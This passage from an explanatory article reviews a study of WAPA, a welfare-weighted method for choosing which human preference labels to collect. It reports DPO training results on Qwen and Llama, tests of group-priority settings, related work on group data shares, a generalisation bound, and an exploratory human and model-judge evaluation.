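| WAPA 20% | 90.4 | 87.5 | 89.9 | 88.0 |

With no human labels, the reference models achieve a Mean of 85.3, compared with 85.5 from collecting 9,424 random labels and using the base model to fill in the missing ones. The reference models alone are also better for the worst-off, with a Tail 1.5 points higher. Results are similar in the other three main collections.

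Better predictions also make the choice of labels less important. WAPA's lead in Mean falls from 4.9 points to 1.6 over random choice and from 3.0 points to 0.3 over disagreement, which has practically the same Tail as WAPA. Much of WAPA's advantage in the main results therefore comes from correcting a weak simulator's mistakes, some of which the developer could avoid by using a stronger simulator.

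This comparison is a little unfair to WAPA, because WAPA selects labels to correct the base model's errors. Once those labels are collected, the base model's remaining predictions are good enough that replacing them with the reference models' predictions lowers Mean from 90.4 to 89.9. A developer who planned to use the reference models' predictions would want labels that correct those models' errors, but Ding and colleagues don't report testing this.

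## What changes in the model trained on the labels

More accurate labels help people only if the model trained on them better predicts what those people want. Ding and colleagues tested this on the four main collections of personas. They found that choosing labels well improved the trained model a little, but favouring particular people when choosing labels made almost no difference.

### The training test

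Each training run started from the same base model, Qwen3-4B, and used DPO on the same comparisons. The developer bought a fifth of the labels and the rest were simulated, so the runs differed only in which fifth was bought. Of two further runs, one used only simulated labels and the other used only dataset labels. All runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

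The researchers tested each model on new comparisons. Some came from the personas in the training data ("seen" personas), with 154 comparisons each. Others came from 43 to 53 personas per collection who had supplied no training data. The model's prediction is the preference probability that DPO computes from the trained and frozen copies, and the score is again 1 minus the Brier loss. Before training, the two copies are identical, so every prediction is 0.5 and every persona scores 75.

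The table averages the results over the four collections. Entropy and WAPA use the combined setting ($\gamma=2$, $\rho=-5$).

| Labels used in training | Seen personas: Mean | Tail | Target | New personas: Mean | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All simulated | 83.2 | 78.4 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 78.9 |
| APL 20% | 83.6 | 79.0 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 79.7 |
| Random 20% | 83.9 | 79.4 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 79.9 |
| Entropy 20% | 83.9 | 79.3 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 79.7 |
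| BAL-PM 20% | 84.1 | 79.7 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 80.3 |
| WAPA 20% | 84.5 | 80.7 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 81.1 |
| All from the dataset | 84.9 | 81.5 | 84.6 | 84.8 | 81.4 |

In every collection, WAPA closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap in Mean between training on simulated labels alone and training on a full set of dataset labels. BAL-PM closed 50 to 59 per cent, entropy closed 40 to 49 per cent, and a random fifth of the labels closed roughly 40 per cent.

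These percentages make the gains look larger than they are, because the whole gap is only 1.4 to 1.9 points. Simulated labels alone had raised the model from 75 to 83.2. WAPA led BAL-PM by 0.3 to 0.5 points in Mean and 0.7 to 1.3 in Tail, although its labels were about three points more accurate on average. Out of 100 new comparisons for a seen persona, the model picked the right response about 75 times after training on simulated labels, 76 times with random purchases, 77 times with WAPA and 78 times with every label.

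The three reference models together scored about 85 on the training comparisons without any training, roughly what Qwen scored on new comparisons after training on every label. The two sets of comparisons differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable. But a developer who can afford to run larger models for its users might gain more from doing so than from any choice of labels.

### A second base model

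Ding and colleagues repeated the test on the North American and African collections with Llama-3.1-8B, an older and larger model from a different family. The table gives the range over both collections and both kinds of persona.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in Mean between all simulated and all dataset labels | 1.4 to 1.7 points | 6.1 to 6.4 points |
| WAPA's gain over all simulated labels | 1.1 to 1.4 points | 1.8 to 2.1 points |
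| Share of the gap closed by WAPA | 75 to 86% | 28 to 33% |
| Share closed by random purchases | 36 to 43% | 23 to 24% |

WAPA gained more points on Llama than on Qwen but closed a much smaller share of the gap, because Llama had far more to gain from the missing labels. On Llama, WAPA still missed about two thirds of the possible improvement, so a developer who read only the Qwen result might wrongly conclude that a fifth of the labels is nearly as good as all of them.

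Some of that missing improvement is in the model's confidence. If we count only whether the model favours the right response, WAPA closed 53 to 61 per cent of Llama's gap. With WAPA's labels, Llama chose correctly about as often as Qwen did after training on simulated labels alone. But Llama's Brier score was lower, so its probabilities must have matched its accuracy less well than Qwen's did.

WAPA still had the highest Mean and Tail of the methods limited to a fifth of the labels. Its Tail on Llama was 0.9 to 1.05 points above that of entropy, the next-best method. But its advantage in Target was sometimes negligible, at 0.004 points over entropy for seen North American personas. APL and BAL-PM both did worse than random selection on Llama, although BAL-PM had been the best alternative to WAPA on Qwen. How well a selection method works therefore depends on the model, but two models are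 too few to show how much. Ding and colleagues changed the model's family and size together, so we can't tell which caused the difference.

### Changing whom the developer favours

The comparisons so far varied the method of finding useful labels. To measure the effect of the welfare function, Ding and colleagues used the WAPA score throughout and trained Qwen on labels chosen under four welfare settings, again for the North American and African collections. These are the results for seen personas.

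| $\gamma$ | $\rho$ | North America: Mean | Tail | Target | Africa: Mean | Tail | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 84.47 | 80.26 | 85.18 | 84.74 | 81.12 | 84.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 84.47 | 80.27 | 85.08 | 84.72 | 81.25 | 83.90 |
| 1 | −5 | 84.48 | 80.36 | 85.07 | 84.77 | 81.21 | 83.98 |
| 2 | −5 | 84.45 | 80.25 | 85.12 | 84.77 | 81.23 | 83.98 |

No column varies by more than 0.13 points. By comparison, WAPA beat random purchases and entropy by at least 0.37 points on every measure in these collections.

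The second row is the strongest evidence against group priority. Doubling the priority group's weight at $\rho=1$ made the group's labels 9 to 10 points more accurate, but the model trained on those labels predicted the group's preferences 0.10 points worse in both collections. At $\rho=-5$, the same doubling raised Target by 0.05 points in North America and by 0.0002 in Africa.

Changing the curvature did slightly better. With equal weights, lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −5 raised Tail by 0.10 points in North America and 0.09 in Africa, and raised Mean by less than 0.04. With double weight for the group, the same change lowered Tail by about 0.02 points in both regions.

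For the other two collections, Ding and colleagues trained models only under the average and combined settings. Target for seen personas was 0.19 points higher under the combined setting than under the average setting in Asia and 0.04 lower in Europe, although the group's labels were about four points more accurate.

### Why the priority group gained so little

One reason is that extra labels for the group could hardly have helped. Under the average setting, Target in North America, Africa and Asia was already within 0.1 points of what the model achieved with every label in the dataset.

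In Europe, however, Target was 83.8 under the average setting and 84.7 with every label. The combined setting gained none of that 0.9-point difference, so something other than a lack of room for improvement must explain the result, at least in that collection.

The most likely explanation is that all the personas share one model. New personas, who had supplied no labels, gained 1.25 points in Mean from the labels collected under WAPA, while seen personas gained 1.35. If a label mainly taught the model about the person who supplied it, new personas should have gained far less. Most of what the model learned seems to have been general, such as how a thrifty person chooses between two phones, which it could have learned from many different personas.

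In that case, collecting more labels from the group and fewer from everyone else could harm the group too. Many of the group's extra labels replaced simulated ones that were already nearly correct, while larger errors elsewhere remained in the data. The European result also fits this explanation, because predictions for the group improved when everyone's labels were correct but not when the developer shifted labels towards the group.

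The data may exaggerate how much people have in common, because a language model produced all the preferences and may have linked them to profiles in the same way throughout. Real people probably vary more, though the PRISM-X results suggest that they also have a good deal in common.

The 0.1-point fall in Target could also be due to chance. The priority group in each of the two collections has seven personas with 154 test comparisons each, or 1,078 in total. If a dozen predictions for the preferred response slipped from 0.6 to 0.5, Target would fall by 0.1 points. Ding and colleagues trained each model once, with the same random seed, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary if they trained the models again. The fall is therefore weak evidence that priority harms the group. It is much better evidence that priority brought no large benefit, because WAPA's labels raised Target by 0.5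 to 0.9 points over random ones in these collections, and a benefit of that size would probably have been visible.

### When a group's share of the data matters

Researchers have studied a similar question in other kinds of machine learning by changing how much of the training data comes from each group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's loss as

$$\text{loss}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

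Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group, $n$ is the total number from all groups, and $\delta_g$ is the loss that no amount of data removes. The exponents $p$ and $q$ set how quickly the loss falls as data is added. The group needs its own data if $\sigma_g$ is large, but examples from any group work equally well if $\sigma_g$ is zero.

In a simple case, two groups differ only in their baseline, and everything else affects both in the same way. The model then needs a group's own data only to learn that group's baseline, and it learns the rest from everyone's data. Something similar may hold for a model that takes personas as input.

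Rolf and colleagues fitted a version of this formula to five datasets. For images of animals and vehicles, a group's loss depended almost entirely on the number of examples from that group, but for book reviews, online courses and income records, the total number of examples mattered more. Shifting data between groups could affect their losses considerably while the population average barely moved, so a developer who watched only Mean could miss a change in who benefits.

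Their formula also gives a reason other than fairness to collect extra data from small groups. Suppose two groups have the same $\sigma_g$, $p$ is 1, and one group makes up 10 per cent of the population. Average loss is then lowest when 25 per cent of the data comes from that group, because a group's first examples reduce its loss the most. But the best share is difficult to estimate. In a test on book reviews, they used a pilot sample of 5,000 to plan a new sample of 40,000. Across ten pilots, the recommended share for one group ranged from almost nothing to 82 per cent.

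Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict which groups need their own data. They fine-tuned pretrained models on datasets of a fixed size, varying a group's share from 0 to 100 per cent. The tasks included finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and detecting toxic comments.

Training on a group's own data did not always make a model more accurate for that group. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether its further training included only them or none of them. But a skin-image model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any images from that source. Neither a group's rarity in the original data nor the model's initial accuracy for that group reliably predicted which groups would benefit from training on their own data, although many fairness methods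 assume that they do.

How differently the model represented the groups internally predicted how much shifting data between them mattered. Alloula and colleagues compared examples with the same correct answer from two groups. When the model represented these examples almost identically, shifting data between the groups changed little. They also proved a version of this for a model whose internal representation stays fixed. If the two groups' representations differ by at most $\varepsilon$ (measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1), changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most $2\varepsilon$ plus the change in overall accuracy.

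This may also help explain Ding and colleagues' result. Their priority groups are random tenths of the personas, so there is no reason to expect the model to represent them very differently from everyone else. Extra labels from such a group are therefore roughly equivalent to extra labels from the whole population. Learners who want Socratic questions, or people who share an unusual religious outlook, might form much more distinct groups and gain more from their own labels. Nobody seems to have tested this with WAPA.

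The parallel is loose because Alloula and colleagues studied tasks with two possible answers, not preference training, and changed how many examples came from a group. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, every persona keeps all of its comparisons, and only the accuracy of the labels changes. Alloula and colleagues also found effects up to ten times steeper when they trained the whole network than when they trained only its last layer, so a developer who trains more of the model than LoRA does might see a larger effect from priority.

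### Refining the simulated labels

Improving the labels that the developer doesn't buy helped the worst-off more than changing whom to favour. Ding and colleagues trained eight new models, one for each collection under the average and combined settings. They used WAPA's purchases and averaged the remaining simulated labels over similar personas.

Tail rose by 0.25 to 0.58 points in all eight cases, for both seen and new personas. Mean changed by less than 0.1 points, and the change in Target ranged from −0.12 to +0.23. For seen North American personas, Tail reached 80.7 to 80.8, about the same as after training on every label in the dataset.

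The gain in Tail is small, but it is several times the gain from lowering the curvature, and it appeared in every test. These models were also trained only once each, so the exact figures are uncertain. The refinement needs no more human labels, only predictions the developer already has. It may work because the worst-off personas are those the base model is confidently wrong about, and averaging makes such predictions less extreme.

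Keeping probabilities instead of forcing each simulated label to 0 or 1 helped the model with no bought labels more than the one with WAPA's labels. When Ding and colleagues trained on forced choices, Mean for seen personas was about 0.2 points lower than with probabilities for the first model and about 0.1 lower for the second. WAPA still beat random purchases and entropy in Mean, Tail and Target, and closed 68 to 82 per cent of the corresponding gap in Mean under the combined setting.

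### What the theory guarantees

Ding and colleagues also prove a bound that connects the accuracy of the labels to the accuracy of the trained model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model's expected Brier loss on a new persona and a new prompt is at most a constant times

$$\bar L+\mathfrak{R}+F+\sqrt{\frac{N+M}{NM}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

$\bar L$ is the average error left in the labels, or 1 minus average supervision utility. $\mathfrak{R}$ measures how flexible the model is, since a more flexible model can fit chance patterns in the data. $F$ measures how poorly the trained model fits its training labels, and the square root term accounts for the random sampling of $N$ personas and $M$ prompts.

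The bound gives a reason to expect better labels to help. It assumes that the developer samples personas and prompts independently and chooses purchases without seeing the answers, which WAPA does. But the bound is far too loose to predict a score. With the African collection's 77 personas and 612 prompts, and 95 per cent confidence, the square root alone is about 0.23. The labels WAPA bought left an average error of about 0.10. Even with a constant of 1 and the other two terms set to zero, the bound is 0.33, which is higher than the 0.25 loss of a model that always predicts 0.5.

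The bound also contains only *average* supervision utility. Two sets of purchases with the same average get the same bound, even if one gives some people much less utility than others. If a developer gives up some average accuracy to help the worst-off or a priority group, the bound gets slightly worse. There is no corresponding result for Tail or Target, so the case for welfare weights after training has to rest on experiments. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing welfare as measured on the labels need not maximize the welfare of the people using the model.

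### What human raters and model judges preferred

A model that can predict which of two fixed responses someone prefers may still not write responses they like, so Ding and colleagues had four trained models write answers for personas from the North American and African collections. Thirteen people ranked the four answers by correctness, usefulness and fit to the persona, without knowing which model had written which. They produced 128 rankings of 96 cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, acting as a judge, ranked the same cases. In the table, 1 is the best rank and random ranking would average 2.5.

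| Labels used in training | Human raters: average rank | Ranked first | DeepSeek: average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 2.75 | 14.7% | 2.42 |
| Entropy 20% | 2.65 | 20.1% | 2.56 |
| WAPA 20% | 2.30 | 27.3% | 2.47 |
| All from the dataset | 2.31 | 37.9% | 2.55 |

On average, the human raters ranked the model trained on WAPA's labels well above the one trained on labels bought at random and about level with the one trained on the full set, though the fully labelled model came first more often. For example, when a persona who prefers traditional methods to technology asked how to balance work and life, the WAPA model and the fully labelled model both suggested keeping a notebook instead of using a digital calendar. The other two models gave advice about rest and reflection but suggested no such tool.

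Ding and colleagues rightly call this evaluation exploratory. They selected the cases for readability and coverage, and some also because the responses differed, so the results may overstate how often a user would notice a difference. Only 20 of the 96 cases had more than one rater. On those, two raters agreed about which of two responses was better 48 per cent of the time, slightly below the 50 per cent expected by chance. They agreed on the best response 33 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

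Random rankings would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between WAPA and random purchases, so the raters may have been responding to a real difference. But they disagreed so much about individual cases that a different thirteen raters could plausibly have produced a different order.

The model judges' rankings are inconclusive. DeepSeek ranked the model trained on random purchases best, and did so again on a larger set of 200 cases. Two other judges, from the Qwen and GLM families, ranked 32 of the cases and both preferred the fully labelled model. GLM put WAPA last. When the researchers reversed the order of the responses, DeepSeek chose a different winner in 42 of the 96 cases. Rewording its instructions did not bring its judgments closer to those of the human raters.

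DeepSeek did much better on the dataset's original pairs, matching the recorded preference 79 per cent of the time. Since those preferences are synthetic, the agreement may partly reflect similarities between language models. Ding and colleagues conclude that these judges can't replace human raters for free responses.

This evaluation does not test the welfare settings, because every model in it that used purchased labels used the average setting, with no group priority and no extra weight for the worst-off. Those models also trained on simulated labels forced to 0 or 1, not on the probabilities used in the main test. Nobody has checked whether raters would notice the effect of changing $\gamma$ or $\rho$.

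The people represented in these experiments are invented, so no one could ask them for their views. The raters had to guess what each person would want, which is the same task that is difficult for the simulators. In a better test, researchers would recruit real users, including a group with distinctive tastes, and buy their labels under several welfare settings. They would train several models under each setting to measure how much the results vary by chance, then have the same users judge the answers without knowing which model produced them.
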